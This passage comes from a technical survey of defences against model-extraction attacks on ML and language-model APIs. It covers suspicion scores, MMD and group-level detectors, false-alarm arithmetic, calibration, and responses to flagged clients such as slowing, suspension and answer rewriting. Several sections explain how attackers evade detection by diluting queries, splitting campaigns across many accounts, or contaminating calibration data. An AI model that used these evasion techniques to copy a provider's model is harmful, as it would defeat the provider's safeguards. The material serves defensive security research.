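A provider of a chat model can't rely on comparing queries with the training data, because that data covers almost every subject. Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, instead give each query in a session a suspicion score based on its wording and position. The score starts at 0.20. A query of at least eight tokens adds 0.15, and words such as "define", "explain" or "which" add as much as 0.15 more. The score also rises with the number of queries in the session, by at most 0.35. Above 0.6, the system adds references to obscure, true but unhelpful facts to its answers, in the hope that an automated attacker will ask about those next.

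The score depends heavily on how long a session lasts. A client whose questions get all the points for wording needs only 0.10 more to exceed the limit. The last part of the score is 0.7 times the share of the attacker's query budget used so far, so the client crosses the limit after a seventh of that budget. That is about 70 queries for a budget of 500 and about 285 for a budget of 2,000. A real provider would have to guess the attacker's budget. A student who asks the model to explain a long list of medical terms would cross the limit at the same point as an attacker.

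Combining the score with the misleading references reduced the copy's agreement with the original by 6.2% on average in tests on medical, financial and legal questions. Dai and Dong acknowledge that splitting queries between sessions delays the response.

### Comparing a window of text with ordinary traffic

Liu and colleagues' detector tests whether a window of queries, taken as a whole, differs from past benign traffic. It doesn't try to recognise individual queries as an attacker's.

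The detector first turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places queries with similar content close together. It then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between a batch of m benign embeddings, x₁ to xₘ, and the n embeddings in the new window, y₁ to yₙ:

MMD² = [1 / (m(m − 1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / (mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums leave out comparisons of a query with itself. The function k, called the kernel, measures how similar two embeddings are:

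k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

The kernel equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on σ. The detector averages four kernels with different values of σ, so the result depends less on any one value.

The formula adds the average similarity within the benign batch to the average similarity within the window, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two. If benign queries have an average similarity of 0.60, both within and between batches, the result for two benign batches is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.60 = 0. If an attacker's queries all follow one template, their average similarity might be 0.80 to each other and 0.55 to benign queries. The result is then 0.60 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.30.

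The provider computes the discrepancy for 1,000 random pairs of benign batches and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile. The detector flags a new window if its average discrepancy from 20 benign batches is above the threshold.

A threshold at the 95th percentile flagged only 0.3% of benign windows, not the 5% one might expect. This is apparently because each calibration value comes from a single comparison, while a window's score averages 20 and so varies less. The rate was 5.3% with one comparison per window and 0.3% with five.

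### The test on 14 pairs of attack and benign queries

Liu and colleagues built 14 pairs, each setting queries from a published attack against benign queries. Several of the benign data sets appear in more than one pair. One pair set an attacker's medical questions against medical questions that people had put to a chatbot. Others set text from Wikipedia against film reviews, news stories or reading-comprehension questions. Every window held 1,500 queries. The team also adapted six older methods to use the same embeddings and benign calibration data. The table shows five of them:

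| Method | Benign windows flagged | 5% attack queries | 10% | 25% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 100% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 99.3% |
| CAP | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 61.9% | 95.4% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 77.8% |

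Mahalanobis distance measures how far queries lie from the centre of the benign ones, allowing for their spread. DATE detects odd wording, and CAP measures how wide a range the queries cover. Mahalanobis distance did best when 5% of queries were attacks, but it also flagged one benign window in seven. In a further test on five of the pairs, lowering MMD's threshold to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, and false positives from 0% to 1.6%.

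Detection rates differed widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. With 10% attack queries, MMD caught at least 99% of windows in 12 of the 14 pairs. In the other two, which mixed Wikipedia sentences with reading-comprehension questions, it caught 61% and 51%. With 5% attack queries, it caught only 4% of windows in each of these two pairs, but it caught every window in the pair where the attacker wrapped each question in a fixed template. Detection thus depends as much on how closely the attacker's topics match customers' topics as on the attacker's share of traffic.

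PRADA's average was poor because its results varied widely. On news stories, it flagged 41% of benign windows but only 10% of windows made up entirely of attack queries. SEAT did better, but only after the researchers changed its rule. The original rule flags windows with too many similar pairs, and it caught 64.3% of pure attack windows. Flagging windows with too few as well raised that to 100%, evidently because some attackers' texts were more varied than the customers'.

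The researchers also ran the older detectors with their original rules. PRADA flagged 51.6% of benign streams and 49.0% of attack streams, no better than chance, while SEAT flagged 14.3% and 15.0%. Good results on images are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector will work on chat traffic.

The 0.3% false-positive rate also needs careful interpretation. It represents six false alarms in 2,100 benign windows, and in each pair those windows came from the same source as the calibration data. This is a reasonable model of a service with one narrow use, but not of individual clients on a general service, where a law firm's queries will differ from average traffic just as an attacker's might. MMD detects only that the queries differ, so it cannot distinguish a new legal customer from someone copying the model's legal knowledge. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*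 has since tried the same statistic on whole weeks of traffic, a harder test.

### Smaller windows, contaminated data and attackers who adapt

A smaller window allows earlier detection but misses more of the attacks that are mixed with ordinary traffic. On five of the pairs, with attack queries making up 5% of the traffic, detection fell from 74.4% in windows of 1,500 queries to 1.2% in windows of 100. At a 10% share, it fell from 93.6% to 4.8%. False positives stayed at or below 1.2%. When at least half of the queries came from the attacker, the detector caught nearly every window at all the sizes tested. A client who sends only extraction queries could therefore trigger an alarm after 100 queries.

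The calibration data must also be clean. Liu and colleagues added attack queries to the supposedly benign pool and measured the effect:

| Attack queries in the calibration pool | Benign windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack queries flagged | Windows with 10% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

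If 5% of the calibration pool is attack traffic, a window with the same share of attack traffic looks normal and a clean window looks strange. A provider that starts monitoring during a large campaign could therefore train its detector to accept the campaign and flag ordinary customers. Updating the pool carries the same risk, but without updates it goes out of date as customers' interests change. The researchers recommend a trusted core of benign queries and controlled updates.

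They also tested one attack, on a model that classifies film reviews, using queries chosen to look more like benign traffic. At a 5% share, detection fell from 84% to 70% with one method of choosing queries and to 78% with another. Detection stayed at 100% for shares of 10% or more. Choosing queries this way also made the copies worse, lowering their agreement with the original from 78% to about 70%. The researchers warn that stronger attackers could probably do better.

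The detector doesn't need much compute. It took about 1.3 seconds per window in a timing test. Changing the embedding model made little difference to its overall accuracy.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Signal | Queries before a verdict | What the provider needs | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction status | How much a client's answers reveal | No fixed number | Labelled examples and a copy of the model for each client, or the boundaries of the tree | Honest clients can score high |
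| SEAT | Pairs of similar queries | About 500 in later tests | An encoder and benign queries | Varied photographs, and text |
| HODA | Hardness of the inputs | 50 to 100 | Snapshots from training and normal images | Honest images from a new source |
| FDINet | Distance from typical training images | 50 | Training data and examples of suspicious images | Has to anticipate attackers' images |
| Session score | Wording and length of a session | About 70 if the assumed budget is 500 | A list of words and an assumed budget | Long honest sessions |
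| MMD | Difference between a window and benign traffic | 1,500, or 100 if most queries are the attacker's | Clean records of past queries | Diluted attacks and unusual honest clients |

The figures in the third column aren't directly comparable, because the researchers tested the methods on different models and attacks. HODA or FDINet would suit a company with an image classifier and access to its training data. Of these methods, only the session score and MMD were designed for a language-model API, and the evidence for MMD is much stronger.

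### Is 1,500 queries early?

For a model that an attacker can copy exactly with 21 queries, or roughly with 1,000, an alarm after 1,500 is too late.

For a language model, whether an alarm at 1,500 queries is early enough depends on what the attacker wants. If the goal is 100,000 answers, the alarm comes after 1.5% of them, when the attacker has spent $15 at one cent a query. But Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 1,500 queries in less than two minutes, so an alarm that nobody reads until the next morning would be far too late. In the 2026 experiments, copies of Llama 3.3 gained little after the first 100 to 1,000 answers, which also suggests that the attacker may get some of the benefit before the alarm.

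In mixed traffic, an attacker with a 5% share sends 75 of the 1,500 queries in each window. If the detector caught 59% of such windows, independently of one another, the first alarm would come after about 130 attack queries on average. For the hardest pairs, where the detection rate is 4%, it would come after about 1,900. The alarm doesn't identify the client responsible, so the provider still has to search the window for the attacker's queries.

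A separate window for each client may never fill. In the campaigns that Anthropic reported, the average account sent about 667 queries, too few to fill a window of 1,500. It would have filled a window of 100 more than six times, and MMD might have caught an account that sent almost nothing but extraction queries. A provider that tests each client separately should therefore use much smaller windows than the main test did, and keep the large ones for traffic from many accounts.

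## Choosing the alarm threshold and the response to a flagged client

A detector gives each client or window a score, and the provider chooses the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attackers but also flags more honest clients.

### Why most flagged clients may be honest

Take a service with 100,000 clients, 50 of them attackers, and a detector that catches all 50. If it wrongly flags 1% of honest clients, that is about 1,000 people or firms, and only about 1 flagged client in 21 is an attacker. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it flags about 100 honest clients, and 1 flagged client in 3 is an attacker. In general,

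share of flagged clients who are attackers = ad / (ad + (1 − a)f)

where a is the share of all clients who are attackers, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate per client.

| False-positive rate | Honest clients flagged | Attackers among flagged clients, if the detector catches all 50 | The same, if it catches 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 33% | 20% |
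| 0.01% | 10 | 83% | 71% |

When attackers are this rare, lowering the false-positive rate improves the list of flagged clients more than catching more attackers does. A detector that misses half the attackers at a false-positive rate of 0.01% gives a list with a far higher share of attackers than one that catches them all at 0.1%, but the 25 attackers it misses keep collecting responses.

A provider rarely knows how many attackers it has. If it had 5 instead of 50, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would again mean that only 1 in 21 flagged clients was an attacker.

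### Counting every test

These figures assume one verdict per client. Most detectors test a client again and again, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. If one test wrongly flags an honest client with probability f, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tests is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a client sends 6,000 queries and the provider runs a test after every 50, for a total of 120 tests. If each test has a 0.6% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.994^120, or about 51%. At 0.1%, it is about 11%. Juuti and colleagues reported both per-test rates for PRADA, though the 0.1% rate leaves out clients who sent successive photographs of one road sign. If every honest client of the service above sent 6,000 queries, the 0.6% rate would produce about 51,000 wrongly flagged clients, and only 1 in 1,000 flagged clients would be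 an attacker. The 0.1% rate would produce about 11,300 wrongly flagged clients, and 1 in 230 flagged clients would be an attacker.

Treating the tests as independent is only an approximation, because PRADA keeps a client's old distances in its list. A client who triggers an alarm at query 3,000 will probably trigger another at query 3,050. At 0.6% per test, the share of honest clients with at least one alarm could be anywhere from 0.6%, if the same clients trigger an alarm at every test, to 72%, if no client triggers more than one. A provider can find the true figure by running the detector over old records and counting the clients with at least one alarm.

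One remedy is to set a stricter threshold for each test. If each of 120 tests has a false-alarm probability of 0.008%, the chance of any false alarm stays below 1%, whether or not the tests are independent. Stricter thresholds also lower the detection rate.

A provider can also add up evidence over time. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* recommends doing this with a test martingale, a running score that starts at 1 and is updated each week. Suppose a detector flags an honest client in 1% of weeks and an attacker in 80%. The provider multiplies the score by 0.80 / 0.01 = 80 after a week with an alarm, and by 0.20 / 0.99, or about 0.2, after a quiet week. It acts when the score reaches 100. An alarm in the first week raises the score to 80, and another in the second week raises it to 6,400. An honest client has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however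 many weeks the provider watches, as long as the chance of an alarm never exceeds 1% in any week.

This caution delays detection. In the paper's tests, one detector that acted on its first weekly alarm typically caught an undisguised campaign in week 1, while the cumulative rule took until week 3. The method also protects only against false alarms that occur by chance, so a law firm whose ordinary questions score as unusual every week will reach 100 as fast as an attacker.

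### The unit of a false-positive rate

Suppose each of 100,000 clients sends 1,000 queries a week, and nearly all are honest. A false-positive rate of 0.1% then gives very different numbers of false alarms, depending on its unit:

| What the 0.1% refers to | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Single queries | 100,000 a week |
| Windows of 50 queries | 2,000 a week |
| Clients, with one verdict a week | 100 a week |
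| Windows of 1,500 queries | 67 a week |
| Whole weeks of traffic, with one verdict on the entire service | One in about 19 years |

When a provider reports a rate below 0.1%, like the one that *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) cites, customers need to know which row it belongs to.

The unit also determines how much a good test result proves. If n independent trials produce no false alarm, the true rate is probably below about 3/n. *The Limits of Query Monitoring* describes a test with no false alarms in 960 windows. The windows came from only 24 weeks, and windows from the same week share users and topics. If each week counts as one trial, the result shows only that the rate is probably below about 12%, rather than the 0.3% that 960 independent windows would suggest. The 0.3% that Liu and colleagues measured calls for similar caution, because they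 drew 50 benign windows of 1,500 queries from a fifth of each benign data set, so many of the windows probably shared queries.

### Calibrating on the provider's own traffic

A threshold that suits one service can fail on another. PRADA raised no false alarms on digits with its threshold at 0.96, but on traffic signs the researchers had to lower it to 0.87. A provider therefore has to calibrate on its own records:

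1. It collects past traffic that it has reason to trust, such as queries from customers with contracts and long histories.
2. It sets some of this traffic aside, preferably the most recent.
3. It scores the rest in the same units as live traffic, and picks the threshold that gives an affordable number of alarms.
4. It counts the false alarms on the traffic it set aside.
5. It repeats the exercise regularly, because customers' queries change.

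Calibration samples should keep real periods of traffic whole. Shuffling queries or accounts breaks up groups of honest users who behave alike, such as a class with the same homework, and makes the threshold too low. Even careful calibration becomes less accurate over time. In one test on chat data, thresholds set once on early weeks raised alarms in 12% of later clean weeks instead of the intended 1%. *The Limits of Query Monitoring* advises providers to expect about twice the intended false-alarm rate and to keep frozen copies of old calibration data beside the updated ones. Providers can then detect a slow shift in the threshold, whether customers or an attacker caused it.

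Trusted traffic also has to include the heaviest honest users. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, simulated a language-model service because no public data set labels real attackers. In the simulation, an account in the middle of an extraction campaign sends about 132 requests a day and an honest power user about 125, so volume can't separate them. The attacker's requests come at more regular intervals and vary less in wording, but an honest company that runs the same job every night would also look regular. Lee chose the simulation's values rather than measuring them, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how large the overlap is on a real service.

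Customers who benchmark a model are even harder to distinguish from attackers. *The Limits of Query Monitoring* simulated groups of 3 and 10 honest accounts working through a standard set of school maths problems. One detector flagged them in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged extraction. No threshold on that detector's score could spare these customers and still catch the attackers. The provider has to ask flagged customers what they are doing, or let customers register a test in advance.

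The records that a provider checks its alarms against contain errors too. In a simulation, Lee assumed that investigators eventually identify only 10% of extraction sessions and take a median of 90 days to do so. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the simulated detector scored 0.993 against the true labels but 0.313 against the late and partly wrong labels that staff would have. Providers will overstate their false-positive rate if they treat every unconfirmed alarm as a mistake, and understate it if they treat every suspension as proof of an attack.

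### Human review, slowing and identity checks

Human review does the least harm because the client's access doesn't change during the review. A reviewer can also check information the detector lacks, including the client's contract and any permission to distil. But review is slow and labour-intensive. At 20 minutes a case, the 1,050 alarms in the 1% example would take 350 hours, and the 150 alarms at 0.1% would take 50. A provider can therefore choose a threshold based on the review hours it has available. Liu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alarms wear analysts down and make a detector less useful. Reviewers may also have to read customers' prompts, which can contain medical or business secrets.

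Slowing a flagged client limits the loss during review. On the entry tier in the earlier example, a client could collect 50,000 answers in about an hour, long before most reviewers would open the case. If the provider automatically holds a flagged client to its own average for the past month, say 2,000 queries a day, the client can collect only 10,000 in five days. An honest client would barely notice unless its traffic had just jumped, for example because it had launched a product or begun a large test. In Lee's simulation, rate limits and similar restrictions expire on a timer. This seems sensible for real services too, since a forgotten restriction can slow an honest client for months. Slowing does little against an attacker who has collected at a steady pace from the start.

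In an identity check, the provider may request evidence that queries can't supply, such as a company registration, a verified payment method or an explanation of the project. Honest businesses can often answer within a day. But the provider also collects personal data from people who have done nothing wrong and excludes some who lack the right documents. The check also fails against an attacker with a convincing front company. A CAPTCHA is a poor substitute because it distinguishes people from programs, and honest API customers use programs too.

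### Suspension

Suspending an account stops it from collecting more answers, but the attacker keeps those already collected. Suspension works less well against someone with a supply of accounts. AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* quotes Anthropic as saying that "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place."

Suspension is the most damaging response for an honest client. If the client runs a product on the model, the product stops for all its users. Suppose the provider suspends every flagged client in the 0.1% example, and each of the 100 honest ones has 500 users. The provider then cuts off 50,000 people to stop 50 attackers, who may return the next day.

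### Altered and withheld answers

A provider can also keep answering a flagged client but return less information, withholding a classifier's probabilities or a language model's detailed reasoning. Honest clients who need that information lose it, but they can at least see what has changed and complain.

Altering the answers is less visible. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second language model rewrite the reasoning in each answer before the client received it. The rewriter had to keep the final answer correct and the text coherent while making the text less useful for training another model. A further model proposed instructions for the rewriter. To compare them, the researchers trained small models on the rewritten answers, as stand-ins for a client's copy, and checked which instructions reduced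 their performance most.

Copies trained on the rewritten text scored below 20% on two sets of maths problems, and their accuracy was up to 61.3% lower than that of copies trained on the original text. Accuracy for ordinary users rose by about 3% on school problems and 22% on harder ones because the rewriter corrected mistakes. That gain may not extend to the services attackers most want to copy. The rewriter had 120 billion parameters and the model it corrected had 7 billion, but the owner of a leading model has no far stronger model to correct its answers. Rewriting also requires running a second model for every answer.

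Paraphrasing the rewritten text before training on it made the attacker's copies even worse. But Ma and colleagues tested only copies trained directly on the text, and they caution that the effect might not fully carry over to copies that differ from their stand-in models.

They also used rewriting to plant a watermark, a hidden association between a trigger and a response, in 10% of the answers. To check a suspected copy, the owner sends it prompts containing the trigger. With 20 prompts, the test detected 99% to 100% of copies and misidentified at most 2% of models that had not learned from the watermarked text. With five prompts, it produced no false positives but detected only 55% of copies of one type. A watermark gives the owner evidence only after copying has happened, and only if the owner can query the copy.

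A provider can rewrite responses for flagged clients alone, whereas some earlier methods retrain the model and so affect everyone. This reduces the total harm from false alarms but increases the harm to each client affected. A university with permission to distil the model might spend months training on spoiled text without learning why its own model failed. Clients can't appeal against a penalty they don't know about, so silent alteration needs evidence nearly as strong as suspension does.

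### Charging computation for information

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* proposes puzzles that get harder as a client learns more than an ordinary user would, so the API provider does not have to decide whether the client is an attacker.

To solve each puzzle, the client's computer must find a piece of text that, when added to a string from the server, produces a hash (a scrambled number) starting with k zeros in binary. This takes 2^k attempts on average, so each extra zero doubles the work, while the server can check the result with one calculation.

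To set k, the provider trains 50 to 250 extra models on its data and has them vote on each query. When they disagree, the answer reveals more about the training data, so the provider gives the query a higher score. The provider adds up each client's scores and compares the total with what an ordinary client would have reached after the same number of queries. If the difference is x, the required time grows by a factor of 1.0075^x, which is about 2 for a difference of 100 and about 1,760 for a difference of 1,000.

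The researchers measured the total time for several clients of a CIFAR-10 photo classifier:

| Client | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Accuracy of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 9,000 | 2.5 minutes | 3 minutes | 65.7% |
| Attacker with suitable photographs | 8,000 | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 91.7% |
| Attacker with photographs of other things | 30,000 | 8 minutes | 24 hours | 87.8% |
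| Attacker with generated images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |

The attacker with suitable photographs made the best copy and faced almost no extra delay, because those queries look like an ordinary user's. The delay may hinder the other attackers less than it seems to, because they can split the puzzles among many computers, and 24 hours on one rented processor core costs perhaps a dollar or two.

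Splitting queries across several accounts weakens the scheme further. The price rises exponentially with each client's running total, so ten accounts with a difference of 100 each pay far less in total than one account with a difference of 1,000. The paper suggests pricing each query separately to prevent this, but leaves testing that to future work.

The puzzles also use honest users' electricity and make them wait, and those with slow devices wait longest. The researchers mention an alternative in which the computer proves that it has waited without calculating anything, but this requires special processor features. For a small classifier, puzzles could still discourage casual copying without accusing anyone. They are hard to justify for a language model, because the provider would first have to train dozens of additional models.

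### Appeals and the privacy of logs

A client who receives a notice needs to know which restriction applies, roughly why, and how to reach a person who can lift it. The provider can describe the pattern ("thousands of similar prompts in one night") without publishing the threshold. Someone other than the first reviewer should decide any appeal. Successful appeals help calibrate the threshold because each is a confirmed false alarm, but they undercount false alarms because some honest clients will move to a competitor instead of appealing.

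A provider can review an appeal only if it still has the queries that triggered the alarm. Keeping every client's queries, however, would expose far more people than the detector flags. It is better to keep only scores or counts for most clients and to store the text of a flagged batch until the appeal period ends. This is easy with the puzzle scheme, which stores one number per client, but harder with PRADA, which has to store many of the inputs. Embeddings fall in between because they omit the wording but still show what a person asked about.

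*The Limits of Query Monitoring* warns that pooling everyone's queries into a single statistic can also open side channels, through which an outsider might infer something about other users from how the system reacts. The paper says that enforcement should follow human review.

### A graded procedure

Whether a response is justified depends on how likely the client is to be an attacker and how much harm a mistake would do. If p is the probability that the client is an attacker, B the benefit of stopping an attacker and H the harm to an honest client, acting is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)H, or

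p > H / (H + B)

Suppose wrongly suspending a client does 20 times as much harm as stopping an attacker does good. Suspension is then justified only if the probability that the client is an attacker is above 95%. If slowing a legitimate client does a quarter as much harm as slowing an attacker does good, a probability of 20% is enough to justify slowing the client.

Independent evidence quickly raises the probability that a flagged client is an attacker. On the service with 50 attackers among 100,000 clients, the odds that a random client is an attacker are about 1 to 2,000. An alarm that catches every attacker and 0.1% of honest clients multiplies the odds by 1,000, to 1 to 2. Suppose the account is also new and has no identifiable business behind it, which is true of 80% of attackers and 5% of honest clients. That multiplies the odds by 16, to 8 to 1. If the client then gives no credible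 explanation, which might be true of 90% of attackers and 10% of honest clients, the odds rise by a factor of 9, to 72 to 1.

| Evidence | Probability of an attacker | Response | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm with a 1% false-positive rate | 5% | Human review only | Within a few working days |
| An alarm with a 0.1% false-positive rate | 33% | Temporary slowing, then human review | Slowing within minutes, review within a day |
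| The 0.1% alarm and a new account with no identifiable business | 89% | Identity check and a request for an explanation, with detailed reasoning or probabilities withheld | The same day |
| All of that and no credible explanation | 99% | Suspension, with reasons and a right of appeal | After several days' notice |

The percentages are invented, so a provider would have to use its own. The multiplication is also valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent among honest clients and among attackers. A second content detector adds little evidence, because a company benchmarking the model would probably trigger both detectors. Payment records or a conversation with the client add more.

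The provider can give several days' notice before suspension only because slowing has already limited what the client can take. If reviewers find that the client shares payment details with accounts already confirmed as part of a campaign, they can suspend it within hours. If a model takes very few queries to copy, even slowing the client within minutes comes too late, so the provider should check clients' identities before giving them access.

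## Finding one campaign spread over many accounts

An attacker with many accounts can send so few queries through each one that a detector that examines each client separately has almost no data to work with. If 50 accounts together send 1,640 queries a week, each sends about 33, no more than many ordinary users do. PRADA needs about 100 queries before its first test, so its first test of each account would come after about three weeks. At the same rate, a single account would take about 46 weeks to fill a window of 1,500 queries, the size Liu and colleagues used in their main test.

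Splitting the queries also weakens the evidence from each account, because in many statistical tests the strength of the evidence grows with the square root of the number of queries. If all 1,640 queries together lie 10 standard deviations from normal traffic, one account's share lies only 10 / √50 ≈ 1.4 standard deviations away. About 8% of honest accounts would lie at least that far out in the same direction by chance. Pooling the right 50 accounts would restore all 10 standard deviations, but the provider doesn't know which accounts to pool, and even 300 active accounts contain more than 10^57 possible groups of 50.

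Snigdha Chandan Khilar, an independent researcher, studied this problem in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, published in October 2026. Khilar assumed that a provider had failed to connect the accounts through payment, network or device records, and asked whether it could still find the group from the accounts' queries.

### Real chats with simulated attackers

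The ordinary traffic came from WildChat, a public log of conversations with ChatGPT. The log identifies users only by hashed IP addresses, so Khilar treated each address as an account. This counts people who share an office connection as one account, and anyone whose IP address changes as several.

Khilar designed the monitor using about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024, and kept the last 24 weeks of that period for testing. Khilar set aside another 17 weeks of messages, from May to September 2024, until the design was final.

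To simulate a campaign, Khilar replaced 50 of a week's active accounts with attackers, each sending as many queries as a typical account that week. Most of the attackers' queries came from public collections of training questions, for example in mathematics or programming. The monitor was used to detect whether the week contained a campaign, with a target of false alarms in 1% of clean weeks. In the final evaluation, a detection counted only if the monitor raised an alarm with the campaign present and raised no alarm on the same traffic without it.

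The test included only accounts with at least 10 queries in the week, so attackers made up 14% to 50% of the accounts tested. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 attackers would make up 0.05%.

### How the group monitor works

Each week, the monitor looks for a group of accounts whose queries are unusual in the same way:

1. It turns every query into an embedding and combines each account's embeddings into a fingerprint of its topics.
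2. It compares each fingerprint with ordinary traffic from the four preceding weeks. What remains is the account's deviation, which shows how its topics differ from what people usually ask.
3. It compares the deviations of every pair of accounts and searches for the group that agrees most strongly.
4. It gives that group a score for how concentrated its queries are.
5. It raises an alarm if the score is above the 99th percentile of scores from whole past weeks, each compared with the four weeks before it.

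The fingerprint for account a consists of 300 sums of the form

ρₐ(ω) = e^(−iω·x₁) + … + e^(−iω·xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the embeddings of the account's n queries, and ω is a randomly chosen direction and scale. Each term is an arrow of length 1 whose angle depends on where the query lies in the space of topics. If four queries on one topic give angles of 0°, 0°, 10° and −10°, the arrows add up to a length of 3.97. If four unrelated queries give 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, they cancel out.

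The deviation is

yₐ = Σ^(−1/2) (ρₐ − nμ) / √n

Here μ is the average arrow for one ordinary query, and Σ describes how much these arrows vary. Subtracting nμ removes the effect of topics that are popular with everyone. The other terms put busy and quiet accounts, and common and rare topics, on the same scale.

Khilar built three versions of step 3. The plain version counts the size of each deviation, so one honest person with an unusual interest can dominate the search. Suppose two attackers each have a deviation of (6, 8), and a student who asks only about chemistry has (−12, 5). The agreement between the attackers is 6 × 6 + 8 × 8 = 100, but the student's agreement with himself is 12 × 12 + 5 × 5 = 169. If ordinary questions make up half of each attacker's queries, their deviations shrink to (3, 4) and their agreement falls to 25.

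Hollowed selection, the second version, leaves out each account's agreement with itself and compares only the directions of the deviations. The two attackers' deviations point the same way before and after dilution, so their agreement stays at its maximum of 1. This version also removes any shift in topics that all accounts share that week.

To avoid trying every group, the monitor computes the leading eigenvector of the table of agreements. This gives each account a weight, with the largest weights going to accounts that agree with one another. If 50 accounts agree at 0.5 with each other and at zero with everyone else, their combined strength is 49 × 0.5 = 24.5. The monitor then selects the smallest group of accounts that carries half of the total weight. The third version, multi-outlier selection, scores up to 20 such groups and keeps the highest score.

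The score in step 4 compares two scales:

T = ln S(broad) − ln S(fine)

S is 1 for unrelated queries and rises as they cluster. A group that asks many different maths questions might have S = 60 on the broad scale and S = 2 on the fine scale, which gives T = ln(60/2) = 3.4. Accounts that paste nearly identical text might have S = 60 and S = 40, which gives T = ln(60/40) = 0.4. Because T compares two values of S from the same group, changes in overall traffic largely cancel out.

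### What the group monitor caught

On the 24 test weeks from the design period, the plain version far outperformed a test that judged each account singly:

| Attackers' queries | Plain group monitor | MMD | Each account singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated maths questions | 93% | 60% | at most 1% |
| Generated programming tasks | 62% | 32% | 0% |
| Generated tasks on many subjects | 1% | 1% | 0% |
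| Real prompts on one narrow topic | 12% | 27% | 0% |
| Random real prompts | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| False alarms | 0.7% | 11.6% | 5.3% |

The group monitor could detect a campaign on a narrow subject that ordinary users rarely asked about, but it missed nearly all campaigns that covered many subjects. MMD, which compares all of a window's queries with past benign traffic, produced too many false alarms because the number of users and their interests changed from week to week. Part of the group monitor's advantage over MMD came from its threshold, which suited later weeks better. With an idealised threshold for each detector, set on the test weeks themselves to give 1% false alarms, the plain version of the group monitor caught 80% of the maths campaigns and MMD caught 58%.

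These percentages are imprecise. In four runs with different random draws, the plain version's detection rate for maths campaigns ranged from 79% to 93%.

Each alarm also came with a list of suspected accounts. In these tests, 94% to 100% of the accounts listed by the plain version belonged to attackers, but the list included only 12% to 31% of the attacking accounts, or about 6 to 16 of the 50, so suspending the listed accounts would leave most of the campaign running.

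### The 17 untouched weeks

Khilar had chosen many details of the later versions after seeing results on those 24 weeks, which makes the results look better than they would on new data. For a fairer test, Khilar fixed the design, wrote down 13 predictions and ran the monitor once on the 17 later weeks:

| Traffic | Plain version | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
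| Generated maths questions | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Maths questions diluted with ordinary prompts | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign designed to be least detectable | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Ten honest accounts running a maths benchmark | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Three honest accounts running it | 88% | 34% | 93% |

The main result held up, with detection rates of 86% to 100% for undiluted maths campaigns and about 2% false alarms. Two of the three versions failed to detect diluted campaigns, but hollowed selection still caught 57% of them, and 89% when Khilar used a different embedding model. In a further test that included less active accounts, it caught 96%.

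The 1.9% false-alarm rate is an average over several samples of accounts that Khilar tested from each of 17 weeks. Two or three of those weeks had at least one false alarm, and 17 weeks are too few to measure a rate near 1% accurately.

Detection failed most when campaign traffic had already contaminated the weeks used to set the threshold. It fell from 98% to 32% for hollowed selection, from 89% to 0% for multi-outlier selection and from 80% to 2% for the plain version. A long history gives little protection because the threshold is the 99th percentile of past scores, so contaminated samples can determine it once they make up more than 1% of the history.

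### Unusual topics and honest benchmarks

The score was detecting groups of accounts that shared an uncommon topic. Khilar originally expected it to detect generated training data, which covers a topic widely without repeating itself, but further tests ruled this out. The plain version of the score caught 94% of campaigns that used maths questions written by people, compared with 79% of those that used generated questions.

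Honest customers' maths benchmarks also have such a topic, so they triggered the plain version in 79% to 80% of the earlier weeks. Benchmarks on a wide range of subjects triggered it only 2% to 7% of the time. Hollowed selection flagged three honest accounts working together less often, but it flagged groups of ten in every untouched week.

### When attackers are a small share of accounts

Khilar also kept the campaign at 50 accounts and 1,640 queries while adding more honest accounts. WildChat had too few active users in any one week, so the larger groups combined accounts from different weeks. The detection rates below use idealised thresholds:

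| Accounts | Attackers' share | Plain version | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% | 0% | 100% |
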